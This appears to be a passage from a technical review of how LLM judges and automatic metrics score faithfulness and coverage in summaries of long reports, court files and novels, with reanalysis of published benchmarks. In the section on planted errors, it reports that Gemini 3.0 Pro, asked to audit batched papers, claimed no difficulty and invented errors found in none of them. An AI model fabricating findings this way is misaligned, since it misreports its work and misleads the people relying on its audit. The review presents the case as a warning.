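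False alarms make the strict rule risky even when it matches the labels. FineSurE, an evaluator that prompts a language model to check each sentence, flagged 1,312 of the 3,143 sentences in the arXiv and GovReport summaries, although raters had found errors in only 320. It caught about 90% of those errors, so it must also have flagged about 36% of the sentences that raters had accepted. Some of the extra flags may be errors that the raters missed, but a false alarm rate anywhere near 36% would make almost every 15-sentence summary fail.

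The study also compares ways to split the source. It tests an earlier method from Zhong and Litman (2025) that divides texts by discourse structure and gives some summary sentences more weight than others. Applied to the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck, the method raised the correlation on the arXiv and GovReport summaries from 0.35 to 0.62. On UniSumEval, a collection covering five kinds of text, it lowered the correlation from 0.41 to 0.17. Weighting alone gave 0.34 on the arXiv and GovReport summaries and 0.32 on UniSumEval, so the new splitting accounts for nearly all of the gain and most of the loss. A splitting method that works on reports and papers may fail on meetings, interviews or stories.

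UniSumEval also allows a comparison between older summarisers (BART and T5) and proprietary ones (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1). The figures are Pearson correlations with the percentage of consistent sentences.

| Evaluator | Older models | Open language models | Proprietary language models | All summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| Gemini | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
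| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| AlignScore | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.04 | 0.21 |

GPT-4o's scores had an overall correlation of 0.51 with human ratings, but they were almost useless for ranking the proprietary models' summaries, where the correlation was 0.02. Zhong and Litman suggest that these models' errors are subtler. A narrower range of quality could also explain the drop, because most of these summaries may have no errors at all. By the range restriction formula, Gemini's correlation would fall from 0.59 to 0.14 if the spread of human scores shrank to about a fifth, which is possible for summaries of four or five sentences. GPT-4o's drop would require the spread to shrink to about 3%, though with roughly 330 summaries the true correlation could be as high as 0.13. Reporting the spread of human scores for each generation would show how much of the drop comes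 from the narrower range.

All three proprietary models are now old, so an evaluator's good results on BART summaries may be weak evidence of how well it would do on a current system's output.

### Near-perfect agreement over a few systems

Some studies of long texts report much higher agreement, but they measure it on the average scores of whole systems. *CourtPressGER* (Nagl, Elganayni and colleagues, 2025) had language models write press releases about decisions by Germany's highest courts. The decisions averaged about 10,800 tokens and the courts' own press releases about 1,400. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the models' releases, and three people, including a licensed attorney, ranked the releases for 14 cases. Across ten system configurations, Spearman's correlation between Claude's scores and the human ranks was −0.939. This is strong agreement, and the sign is negative because rank 1 is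 the best.

The ten configurations form three clearly separated groups:

| Group | Configurations | Claude's score, 1–10 | Mean human rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Llama 70B | 4 | 7.1–8.0 | 2.7–3.7 |
| Mistral 7B, Llama 8B and EuroLLM 9B | 4 | 5.0–6.3 | 5.4–8.3 |
| Teuken 7B | 2 | 3.1 | 10.2–10.4 |

An evaluator that put these groups in the right order but ranked at random within each one would still reach 0.87 on average. Within the middle group, Claude's ranking has a correlation of only 0.4 with the human ranking. Raters placed the Mistral configuration that summarised each decision in stages second in this group, while Claude placed it last.

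With the formula above (b is 3 and c is √(1 + r²/2) for Spearman), the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.939 over ten systems is 0.69 to 0.99. This interval is probably too narrow. In simulations by Deutsch and colleagues, nominal 95% intervals from this formula contained the system-level correlation for new systems and documents only 72% to 87% of the time. Resampling both systems and documents raised coverage to 82%, 94% and 98% in the three collections they tested. The ten configurations also come from only six base models. Nagl and colleagues acknowledge that their human evaluation is small. Claude also wrote the prompts that told the models what to produce.

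*EVA-Score* (2024) reports system-level Spearman and Kendall correlations of exactly 1 for its evaluator, which extracts facts from the candidate and from a reference summary and counts how many match. The rank correlations for all eleven evaluators in the comparison are values that arise from ranking just four items. Random scores would put four items in the right order one time in 24, so if eleven evaluators scored at random and independently, there would be a 37% chance of at least one perfect result. Swapping two neighbours in the ranking would reduce Spearman's correlation from 1 to 0.8 and Kendall's to 0.67.

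On individual texts, the same evaluator's Spearman correlation was 0.67 and its Kendall correlation was 0.50. These are still the best rank correlations in the comparison, and they are a better guide to how it would perform on a new summary. They aren't direct evidence about the effect of source length, because *EVA-Score* never compares a summary with its source.

### Why less source looked better in 2023

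Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 did clearly better with a shorter extract, while GPT-4o in LongFormFact did as well with the full source as with parts. Different summaries can't be the main reason the results differ, since both studies use human ratings of GovReport, arXiv, PubMed and SQuALITY summaries. On arXiv and PubMed, the two shared collections whose sources have natural parts, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 2.0 and 4.1 points higher with the full source than with parts.

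The experiments also differ in how much of the source the judge reads. An extract leaves out most of the source, but when Wan and colleagues split the source, GPT-4o still read every part, relevant or not. LongFormFact therefore shows that GPT-4o doesn't need the source to be split, but it doesn't test whether a well-chosen extract would improve its judgments.

GPT-4 judged consistency on GovReport better from the first 4,096 tokens than from the "full" report. Cutting the report to 4,096 tokens should remove more evidence than cutting it to GPT-4's limit of 8,000, so that limit alone does not explain the 2023 gain.

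A faulty source file might explain more. Wu and colleagues report an average of 8,553 tokens for the GovReport sources, but Wan and colleagues count 2,353 words for the sources of 147 of the rated summaries, and Zhong and Litman count 2,008. At about 1.3 tokens per word, that is 2,600 to 3,100 tokens, close to the 3,300 implied by the price of GPT-4's full-source judgments. A shortened version of the reports may be in circulation. If GPT-4 received that version as the "full" source while the extracts came from complete reports, the extracts could contain evidence that the full source lacked. GPT-4o's GovReport result would then also be weak evidence about long sources.

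Wu and colleagues probably swapped the source lengths they report for PubMed and SQuALITY. They give 4,331 tokens for the SQuALITY stories and 7,333 for the PubMed papers, but LongFormFact counts 5,946 words for the stories and 3,299 for the papers. If the lengths were swapped, a 4,096-token extract leaves out more than 40% of an average story, rather than the 5% implied by the reported length. That would make it less surprising that such extracts gave a different correlation from the full source.

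Some evidence for shorter extracts is unaffected by these problems. With sentences selected by ROUGE, raising the limit from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens lowered GPT-4's correlation for consistency on GovReport in all three variants, from 0.55 to 0.51, 0.62 to 0.55 and 0.62 to 0.50. It also fell on arXiv, by 0.04 to 0.12. These comparisons don't involve the full-source baseline or the choice of the best of 48 settings, and every extract fitted in the window. They suggest that GPT-4 judged faithfulness a little worse when given more text, though the effect is much smaller than the headline gain on GovReport.

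Neither study can show whether GPT-4o has overcome this weakness, because they used different measures as well as different judges. Wu and colleagues correlated graded scores, while LongFormFact uses balanced accuracy on binary labels, and Zhong and Litman found no significant relation between evaluators' rankings on those two measures in any of their four collections. Testing a current model on both the 2023 extracts and the complete sources, and reporting both measures for each, would show whether the judge or the measure explains the difference in results.

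## Judging coverage, and sources as long as a book or a court file

Coverage is hard to judge from a short extract of the source, because a search that starts from the summary's claims tends to miss whatever the summary left out. In a novel or court file of 100,000 tokens or more, the evidence for a single claim may also be spread across several distant passages, so a short extract may contain only part of it.

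### An omission that the extract hides

An invented lawsuit has a file of 120,000 tokens and this summary: "In 2021, prisoners sued the county over medical care in its jail. The judge refused to dismiss the case and certified a class." The evaluator is allowed to read only three passages from the file. A program picks the three that share the most words with the summary, ignoring common words like "the" and "in". The last column gives the counts with a third sentence added to the summary: "The county settled for $1.2 million and agreed to hire four nurses."

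| Passage in the file | Words shared with two sentences | Words shared with three sentences |
|---|---|---|
| The prisoners sued the county in 2021 over medical care in its jail. | 7 | 7 |
| The judge refused to dismiss the case. | 4 | 4 |
| The judge certified a class of prisoners. | 4 | 4 |
| Defendants will pay $1.2 million and hire four nurses to end the lawsuit. | 0 | 5 |

For the two-sentence summary, the program picks the first three passages, which together contain every word it counts. The summary leaves out how the case ended, but it covers everything in the extract, so nothing there would lead the evaluator to mark it down. A larger extract probably wouldn't help, because hundreds of other passages in such a file would mention the prisoners, the county or the judge and rank above the agreement.

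When the summary includes the third sentence, the settlement agreement rises to second place and displaces one of the two rulings from the extract. The extract then lacks support for part of the better summary, which may therefore score lower than the incomplete one. To find what the incomplete summary omits, an evaluator has to base the search on something other than the summary, such as a standard question about whether the case settled and on what terms.

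### Coverage scores on long reports

Nguyen and colleagues compared 14 conventional metrics and several LLM judges with human ratings on seven collections, including news, scientific papers, government reports, Reddit posts and patents. The news summaries come from SummEval. The table gives Kendall's τ, apparently between average scores for whole systems.

| Summaries | Quality | Three LLM judges, range | Majority vote of the three | Best conventional metric |
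|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Fluency | 0.69 to 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| News | Coherence | 0.37 to 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| News | Coverage | 0.64 to 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| arXiv | Coverage | 0.15 to 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GovReport | Coverage | −0.31 to −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| GovReport | Accuracy | 0.00 to 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.52 |

The paper concludes that LLM judges are strong on linguistic quality and weak on the coverage of long documents. But the GovReport summaries have no ratings for fluency or coherence, so that contrast also compares different texts. The three coverage rows are a better comparison because the same judges rate the same quality in each. These small models ranked news summarisers well but were useless for government reports. GPT-4 also did poorly on government reports in Wu and colleagues' 2023 experiment.

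The conventional metrics that agreed best with human ratings of coverage don't measure coverage. On news, the best was the Dale–Chall readability formula, which uses sentence length and unfamiliar words and ignores the source. On GovReport, it was a version of SummaC, which checks faithfulness and cannot detect omissions. The systems that wrote more faithful summaries probably also covered more. On single GovReport summaries, SummaC's scores had almost no relation to relevance. A developer who used SummaC to choose between new systems could pick one that writes faithful but incomplete summaries.

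One of the 14 metrics, BLANC, is relevant to coverage because it measures how much a summary helps a language model fill in words deleted from the source. It reached 0.58 on arXiv and 0.39 on GovReport, although with 12 systems the GovReport figure could be due to chance.

### A checklist that doesn't depend on the summary

*GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) uses a fixed checklist of 26 items that a summary of a US civil rights lawsuit should contain, including the filing date, the parties, the court's rulings and the terms of any settlement. A language model lists the values it finds for each item in the candidate summary and in one by a legal expert, then compares the two lists. If the expert gives three rulings and the candidate gives two of them plus one that the expert doesn't mention, precision and recall are both two thirds. For items with a single value, partial matches earn half a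 point. The checklist score is the F1 over all values, on a 100-point scale.

In this study, 78% of the expert summaries contained facts outside the checklist's 26 items, so the method scores those facts separately.

The checklist shows what a summary leaves out. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 12 summarisers from 2025 and earlier, had a precision of 66.6 and a recall of 55.3 over 100 cases, so it lost more by omitting material than by adding it. Only eight of the cases had settlement terms, usually near the end of the file, and Gemini's summaries omitted at least some of the terms in all eight.

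An expert summary takes between one and four hours to write. Dou and colleagues therefore also tried to fill in the checklist directly from the court documents, which would let an evaluator judge coverage without a reference. They compared three ways of reading the file:

- GPT-4.1 read all the documents in one prompt, once for each of the 26 items.
- Smaller open models read the file in chunks of 16,000 tokens, from beginning to end, and updated a running answer to each item after every chunk.
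- An agent, meaning a model that chooses its own next step, decided what to read. It could list the documents, read up to 10,000 tokens of one, search for a pattern of characters, and look up, add or replace checklist entries.

After each action, the program rebuilds the agent's prompt from the checklist so far and a record of earlier steps, with only the last five results in full. This keeps the prompt short even in a long search. The best arrangement used a separate agent for each of the 26 checklist items, and a single agent responsible for all of them did worse.

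To test these methods, the researchers collected 160 hours of human annotation, including 5,442 judgments on checklist items. The annotators were four undergraduates, who filled in the checklist for 40 cases from the expert summaries by correcting GPT-5's answers. On the ten longest summaries, the average agreement score between pairs of annotators was 83.6.

The table covers all 26 items for each of the 40 cases, which makes 1,040 entries. The annotators had an answer for 651 of them and left 389 empty.

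| Reading method | Model | Checklist score | Left blank, of 651 | Filled in, of 389 that should be empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file | GPT-4.1 | 46.9 | 49 | 107 |
| Agent | Qwen3 30B | 43.5 | 39 | 102 |
| Every chunk in turn | Qwen3 30B | 38.8 | 15 | 188 |

The agent and chunk methods can be compared more fairly because they used the same model. The whole-file method used a different and probably stronger model, so its 3.4-point lead is weak evidence about the effect of reading method.

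All three scores are far below the 72.2 that GPT-5 reached when it filled in the checklist from the expert summaries. That score is biased in GPT-5's favor because the annotators started from its answers. But GPT-oss 20B, a small open model, reached 69.2 on the same task, so the large gap is between reading a summary of about 1,100 words and reading a court file.

Part of the gap arises because the annotators worked from the expert summaries. If a method finds a true fact in the documents that the expert chose to leave out, it counts as an error, which penalizes the most thorough method most. In 38 cases the expert summary mentioned no reports by a court-appointed monitor, and the chunk method entered some in 29 of them. Some of those entries may be real. The researchers blame mistakes that enter the running answer early and are never removed. That is plausible, but the count of 188 wrongly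 filled entries is best read as an upper limit.

### What the token savings mean

The agents used 2.8 million tokens, 36% fewer than the whole-file method and 59% fewer than the chunk method with the same model. The whole-file method is a high baseline, though, because it reads the entire file 26 times. Dividing its total by 26 gives roughly 170,000 tokens for one reading of an average case, so a single prompt that asked for all 26 items would use about a sixteenth of what the agents used. Dou and colleagues found that separate questions gave more accurate answers, but a developer on a small budget might accept the lower accuracy.

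They then tried the method on ten systematic reviews of health research published by the organisation Cochrane. The reviews averaged about 60,000 tokens, and the researchers changed only the checklist, which now had 29 items. The agent scored highest, at 39.5, and used 77% fewer tokens than whole-document reading and 83% fewer than chunk-by-chunk reading. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because one biology student supplied all the human answers. The task may also have suited the agent, because the researchers presented each section of a review (background, methods, results and so on) as a separate document.

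### What each way of reading can miss

Even with the whole file in its prompt, a model can miss a fact that appears only once. The model that read whole files left blank 8% of the entries that annotators had filled in. A reader can't tell from its output whether a case never settled or the model missed the settlement.

Reading every chunk reduced blanks to 2%, but the model processes each chunk without the rest of the source. A ruling may look final in one chunk when an appeal court's reversal appears 80,000 tokens later, and the running answer is right only if the model then corrects it.

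An agent can miss whatever it decides not to open. On average, each Qwen3 agent made 2.5 reading calls, which covered at most about 25,000 tokens of the file, and half ran a search. In the invented lawsuit, a search for "settle" would fail because the agreement only mentions paying "to end the lawsuit". The agent would have to notice the document's title in the list or think to read the last few filings. In both the legal and the medical tests, agents had higher precision and lower recall than the other methods, which is a disadvantage when the purpose is to detect omissions.

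All three methods often missed settlement terms. The annotators recorded these terms in 12 of the 40 cases. The agent left the entry blank in seven of the 12, and the other two methods did so in five. A model could read every page and still miss the terms, possibly because the checklist counts an agreement as a settlement only if the court did not enter it as an order, and otherwise as a decree. The chunk method may have put some agreements under the wrong heading.

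### Key facts from every part of a novel

Novels differ too much to share a checklist the way lawsuits can. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (Deng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write a new list for each book. GPT-4o extracted key facts from every 4,000-token chunk of 16 novels, averaging 101,000 tokens each, and sorted the facts into central themes, supporting points and details. Language models then read a whole novel and answered questions about it with short summaries. Each question was based on one chunk.

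Once the list exists, the evaluator can judge coverage just by checking which of the chunk's key facts appear in the answer. GPT-4o agreed with expert labels on 98.1% of these checks. For faithfulness, it agreed on 91.6% when it read the relevant chunk, whereas an earlier GPT-4o evaluator that read the full novel agreed on 52.9%. The cost fell from $10.50 to $0.53.

A short source did not guarantee close agreement with the experts. Given the same chunks, the cheaper GPT-4o mini agreed with them on 64.3% of faithfulness labels, slightly less than crowdworkers did (67.8%).

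The large gain also depends on knowing in advance which chunk is relevant. A summary of the whole book doesn't indicate this, and one chunk can't confirm a statement whose evidence is in another chapter. In the main experiment, the evaluator accepted as faithful only 27% to 46% of the sentences that matched none of the chunk's key facts. Deng and colleagues treat the rest as hallucinations, but some may be true statements from elsewhere in the novel.

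### Checking claims against a whole book

*FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024), the first large test of faithfulness for book summaries, avoided paying people to read novels by recruiting 14 people who had already read recent ones for pleasure. They judged 3,158 claims from model-written summaries of 26 books averaging 121,000 tokens, at a total cost of $5,200.

The researchers then gave language models one claim at a time and varied the evidence. This test used seven of the books and 723 claims, 69 of which readers had marked unfaithful. F1 here combines recall and precision in spotting unfaithful claims.

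| Evidence | Model | F1 on unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.17 |
| Quotations chosen by the readers | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.26 |
| Five retrieved passages | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.25 |
| Whole book | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.39 |
| Whole book | Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 |

Flagging every claim would score 0.17, so retrieval was only slightly better than no checking. The five passages held at most 1,280 tokens, about 1% of an average book. Better searching alone would not have solved the problem, because scores were no higher with the readers' own quotations. About half of the unfaithful claims the researchers analysed could be rejected only through indirect reasoning. For example, one summary said that a character's mother confronts another character. This never happens in the novel, but no single passage can show that it doesn't.

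The readers also complained of missing content in 52% of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus, the best summariser, and in 85% of those by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The automatic checks covered only faithfulness, so they could not have found these omissions.

A later test reversed the ranking of retrieval and whole-book reading. In *VeriTrail*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) generated new summaries for 22 of the books and extracted 734 claims. When a claim repeated one that people had already judged faithful, they kept that verdict, and they labelled the rest themselves. All figures are percentages.

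| Method | Model | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole book | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.8 | 31.2 | 33.7 |
| Whole book | GPT-4.1 mini | 58.2 | 17.7 | 68.0 |
| Chunks of about 32,000 tokens | MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 69.0 | 60.4 | 29.9 |
| 15 retrieved passages | GPT-4o | 76.5 | 69.8 | 39.6 |
| Tracing, stops at first failure | GPT-4o | 84.6 | 86.5 | 44.1 |
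| Tracing, stops after three failures | GPT-4o | 83.6 | 70.8 | 75.6 |

Retrieval had several advantages here. It used embeddings instead of word matching, returned 15 passages instead of five, and passed them to GPT-4o, which was not one of the two models that read whole books. Fifteen was also the best of eight settings tested on the same claims. The results show that retrieval can work for books, but not that GPT-4o would have done worse with the whole text.

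Tracing relies on how the summaries were made. A model first summarised sections of the book, then merged those summaries in stages. The checker starts with the texts used directly to produce the final summary and selects sentences relevant to the claim. It gives a provisional verdict, then moves to the texts those sentences summarise, and so on down to the book itself. If it finds no support, it widens the search to the sources of everything it has just read. Like the legal agent, it uses earlier findings to decide what to read next, but it needs the intermediate summaries, which an outside evaluator seldom has.

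If the checker stops at the first failure, it catches most unsupported claims, but more than half of its flags are wrong. If it is allowed three failures in a row before stopping, three quarters of its flags are right, but it misses more errors.

The more patient version has an F1 score of 0.73 on unsupported claims, and Gemini with the whole book has 0.32. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.58 for Claude 3 Opus, because Kim and colleagues left out partly supported claims, while Metropolitansky and Larson counted them as unsupported. The models in both tests are also old. No later test on human-labelled book summaries seems to include a model from 2026, so the weak whole-book results may no longer hold.

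The same study included answers drawn from 1,479 news articles totaling 1.19 million tokens. Annotators received only the nine or ten articles on the relevant story, which were enough to settle 87% of the claims. One of the researchers had to check the other 13% against the full set, so even with well-chosen sources, annotators would have misjudged some claims or left them open.

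## Tests with planted errors and controlled lengths

Human-labelled summaries of novels and court files differ in length, difficulty, author and rater all at once, so the effect of length is hard to isolate. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting the errors themselves. They write one true and one false statement of similar length and insert each into its own copy of a text, which can be as long as they like. They then know which copy is better without asking human raters. If an evaluator picks the better copy less often as the text grows, tired or inconsistent raters can't be the reason.

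Tests with planted errors, however, don't measure how well an evaluator predicts human ratings. An evaluator that catches every planted error may still agree poorly with raters who forgive an isolated mistake. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to notice than the ones summarisers make.

### One false statement in up to 8,000 tokens

In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 answer 100 instructions at eight lengths each, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. For the factuality test, GPT-4o wrote false statements that fitted the surrounding text. For the safety test, the researchers inserted harmful phrases from a fixed list. The better copy of each answer received a similar but correct or harmless statement in the same place, so an evaluator gains almost nothing by favouring longer texts. The rest of the benchmark does not limit the advantage of favouring length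 in this way. Its preferred responses are longer on average in all five categories, and language models chose the preferred responses in four of them.

GPT-4o did relatively well at 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, and its accuracy generally declined at greater lengths. It was also worse at detecting errors in the middle of a response than at either end. The other model tested was a Skywork classifier, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that outputs only a score. Its accuracy depended less on length, but it did best when the error came late. Huang and colleagues suggest that it did so because it was trained on pairs that share an instruction at the start and differ only afterwards.

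Each altered text seems to have contained only one error, though the paper's rate of one insertion per 1,000 tokens could also mean that the longest responses had eight. The test has 7,200 pairs, and 100 instructions at eight lengths with two kinds of error would give only 1,600 if each response produced one pair per kind of error. The total is exactly 7,200 if each response instead produced one pair per 1,000 tokens for each kind, with a single error in a different place each time. In that case, the result shows that GPT-4o was worse at detecting one bad statement when more good text surrounded it. If the longest responses did contain eight errors, the decline in accuracy would be more striking, because finding at least one of eight should be easier than finding a single one.

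Ties could explain part of the difference between the two models. In the main benchmark, a tie between the better and the worse response counts as a mistake, and GPT-4o often gave equal scores there. Its accuracy was 41.1% when it scored responses separately and 60.9% when it chose among them. A classifier almost never produces ties. If GPT-4o also scored the two copies separately in the planted-error test, one false sentence in 8,000 tokens may often have been too little to change its score.

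Huang and colleagues also trained reward models on responses of different lengths. Classifiers scored about the same on the benchmark regardless of the length they were trained on, while models that write out their verdicts tended to score higher after training on longer responses. These models' weakness on long texts may therefore be partly due to a lack of long training examples. However, the planted-error test covered only two models, both from 2024.

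### Scores worse than guessing

*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) examines the effect of source length and introduces a benchmark called Long-RewardBench. In its pairwise task, a judge reads a question, a context of up to 128,000 tokens and two answers, then picks the better answer. The researchers first tested four judges with 8 to 70 billion parameters on two kinds of question, using 150 items in each of seven ranges of context length. With contexts under 1,000 tokens, most judges did well, and the best was nearly perfect on questions about a single document. At 4,000 tokens, all four scored below 50%, and none stayed consistently above 50% at greater lengths.

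Random guessing on 150 items would score about 50% on average, and between 42% and 58% about 95% of the time. One judge scored 0% on the reasoning questions at 128,000 tokens, which guessing cannot explain. Tang and colleagues found that judges with long inputs often failed to answer in the required format. If a judge gave usable answers to 40% of the items and got 70% of those right, its reported accuracy would be 28%. That looks worse than guessing, even though the judge does reasonably well when it gives a usable answer.

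A larger comparison in the same paper gives a different picture of length. These are pairwise accuracies in percent:

| Judge | 4K | 16K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9 | 57.5 | 64.7 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.4 | 59.6 | 69.8 | 80.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.9 | 44.5 | 45.7 | 36.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 44.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 65.4 | 27.4 | 19.0 | 0.8 |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B after long-context training | 65.4 | 54.8 | 52.6 | 73.9 |

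Gemini, Qwen and the retrained Con-J did best on the longest contexts. Gemma-2 scored zeros because its context window is only about 8,000 tokens. Training improved Con-J greatly at 128,000 tokens but not at all at 4,000. It taught the model to follow the answer format on long inputs as well as to judge, so much of the gain probably came from producing usable answers.

Length probably doesn't explain the rise for Gemini and Qwen either, because the mix of tasks also changes between the length groups. Across the whole benchmark, single-document questions make up 4% of the items at 4,000 tokens and 45% at 128,000, while safety questions fall from 24% to none.

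The correct choice is also less certain than in a planted-error test. Tang and colleagues often produced the worse answer by cutting the context or adding irrelevant text before a model responded. They then ranked the answers with automatic metrics, such as ROUGE-L for summaries. A judge that correctly prefers a faithful summary is marked wrong if the unfaithful one shares more words with the reference.

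### The same benchmark with judges from 2026

Newer models don't show the collapse at 4,000 tokens. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested several current judges on 243 Long-RewardBench items. The published groups are small, with nine items at 64,000 tokens, so the table below combines them. The last column is calculated from the overall totals and covers 27 items that were too long for one of the smaller models. All figures are percentages.

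| Judge | 4K and 8K (118 items) | 16K to 64K (98 items) | Longer (27 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 85 | 79 | 89 |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 84 | 78 | 83 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 75 | 68 | 69 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75 | 66 | 91 |

Every judge scores well above 50% at every length. Accuracy drops by 6 to 8 points between the first two columns, but each drop has a standard error of 5 to 6 points, so chance could explain any one of them. All four judges drop, but this is only weak extra evidence of a real decline because they judged the same items. All four then score higher on the longest group than on the middle one, though Opus 5.5 gains only a point. This suggests that the longest items are easier, as they seem to have been for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

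Subramanian also tested decision models, which return a probability for a fixed question in one pass without writing any text. One of them, d1-ultra, got 66% right at 8,000 tokens, 20% at 32,000 and none at 64,000. Its context window holds 32,000 tokens, and it left 92 of the 243 items unanswered, which counted as wrong. Its accuracy was 46% overall and about 74% on the items it answered. Reporting only the overall figure would make a length limit look like poor judgment. However, it answered mostly the shorter items, so the 74% doesn't show how well it would judge long inputs.

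A more direct test of padding uses errors that people had marked. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) hid the true source among ten irrelevant documents and measured how many of the marked errors a judge still found. Recall fell by 2 to 5 points. This drop is consistent with extra text sometimes appearing to support an incorrect claim, but it is far smaller than the loss calculated for a maximum over many chunks. A judge that reads everything at once can ignore a document on the wrong topic, whereas a checker that scores each chunk separately and keeps the highest score cannot discount a false match.

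Context length and the position of the evidence still affect how well current models find a fact. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested a decision model called Jev and two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, on questions with contexts of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. Accuracy fell as the context grew and was lowest when the supporting sentence was near the middle. The task resembles checking one claim against a source, but the models answered questions rather than judging a candidate. On human-rated summaries, the middle position was clearly the worst for GPT-4o in only two of five collections.

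### When a length test measures something else

In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted three errors in each of 150 academic papers: a typo, a reversed claim and an absurd phrase such as "dolphin choir". They asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors in 60 of the papers, first one at a time, then in batches. It found 3 of 6 errors in the single papers, 18 of 30 in small batches and 4 of 144 in large ones. It reported no difficulty with the large batches, and it listed errors that appear in none of the papers, including a "telepathic squirrel".

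Length probably doesn't explain this result, because the "large" batches held eight papers each and one of the "small" batches held seven. The model recovered 15 of 21 errors from that batch of seven, and one more paper can hardly explain a drop from 71% to 3%. The model had to fetch each paper from a web address, so it more likely failed to retrieve most of them and made up its findings. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two causes. The experiment is still a useful warning, because the invented reports had the same format and confident tone as the real ones. A program could have caught them by searching each paper for the quoted error.

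A text with planted errors may also contain mistakes that were already there. Parekh and colleagues cite an earlier study in which experts inserted inconsistencies into technical documents. Reviewers checked what else the models had flagged and found that most of it was genuine mistakes by the original authors. A test that counts everything except the planted errors as a false alarm would penalise evaluators for finding such mistakes.

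Tests with one planted error also do not show whether an evaluator asked to list every error in a text stops too early. *Same evaluation, more tokens* (2025) warns that an evaluator may report too few errors in a long translation if the examples in its prompt are single sentences.

### Edits that should leave the score unchanged

Experimenters can also edit a text without adding errors, in which case its faithfulness score should barely change. Mujahid and colleagues had GPT-4o edit human-written summaries in seven ways and compared six faithfulness evaluators' scores before and after. The edits were paraphrasing, simplifying sentences, swapping in synonyms, using a smaller vocabulary, shortening the summary, rephrasing with negations and adding an unrelated sentence from the source.

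Two of the edits concern length. Shortening summaries lowered AlignScore's average from 0.52 to 0.42 on legal judgments and from 0.18 to 0.11 on fiction. Splitting complex sentences into simpler ones raised one SummaC variant from 0.38 to 0.47 on the legal summaries, but only from 0.13 to 0.14 on fiction. A dense sentence may need evidence from several places in the source, but these evaluators compare it with short snippets. A developer who uses them to choose between two equally faithful summarisers could therefore pick the one that writes simpler sentences.

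Adding a sentence from the source to legal summaries raised the same SummaC variant's score from 0.38 to 0.48. Mujahid and colleagues count this as instability, but a score defined as the average support per sentence ought to rise when a true sentence is added. The summaries have about four sentences, so one extra sentence with a perfect score would raise the mean to about 0.50, close to the observed 0.48.

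The edits with negations caused the largest changes and are the hardest to interpret. GPT-4o was supposed to make replacements such as "not inexpensive" for "expensive", but in the paper's printed example it changed a statement that certain neural networks learn from observations into a statement that they do not. An entailment model classified 54% to 68% of the negated sentences as contradicting the original summary, compared with at most 5% for any other edit. Mujahid and colleagues argue that such a check can flag a sentence even when the summary as a whole keeps its meaning. But the printed example contains plain reversals, so many of the edited summaries probably include real errors.

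| Evaluator | Legal: original, negated | Fiction: original, negated | Science: original, negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84, 0.40 | 0.56, 0.30 | 0.32, 0.19 |
| UniEval | 0.82, 0.39 | 0.68, 0.32 | 0.73, 0.32 |
| AlignScore | 0.52, 0.38 | 0.18, 0.20 | 0.21, 0.20 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33, 0.23 | 0.23, 0.22 | 0.23, 0.22 |

The paper treats the large drops in MiniCheck and UniEval scores as a failure to recognise equivalent statements. But if the edits reversed many of the claims, the scores should have dropped, and the failure is that AlignScore and SummaC-Conv scores stayed steady on fiction and science. Someone would have to read the edited summaries against their sources to settle this.

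### How much evidence to show around each match

MiniCheck read the whole document when it scored the edited summaries, but only retrieved sentences and their neighbours in the same study's test of context. Its average scores for the original summaries were:

| Summaries | Sentence alone | One neighbour each side | Two neighbours each side | Whole document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal judgments | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
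| Fiction | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Scientific answers | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.32 |

People wrote these summaries, so most of their sentences are probably true. As with AlignScore's rise on the legal summaries, higher scores for true sentences don't by themselves show better agreement with human ratings. If, for example, the wider window raised the average for true summaries from 0.47 to 0.60 and the average for false ones from 0.20 to 0.45, the gap between them would shrink from 0.27 to 0.15, and agreement would probably be worse.

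The negated summaries provide a rough check of this for MiniCheck. Given the whole legal judgment, it scored them 0.44 lower than the originals, so it was not simply accepting everything. The study has no such comparison for MiniCheck with the smaller windows, so it can't show whether two neighbouring sentences are better than none, only that they make true sentences easier to accept in law and fiction. For scientific answers, where the evidence comes from several papers, the neighbouring sentences didn't help MiniCheck at all.

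### Combining planted errors with human ratings

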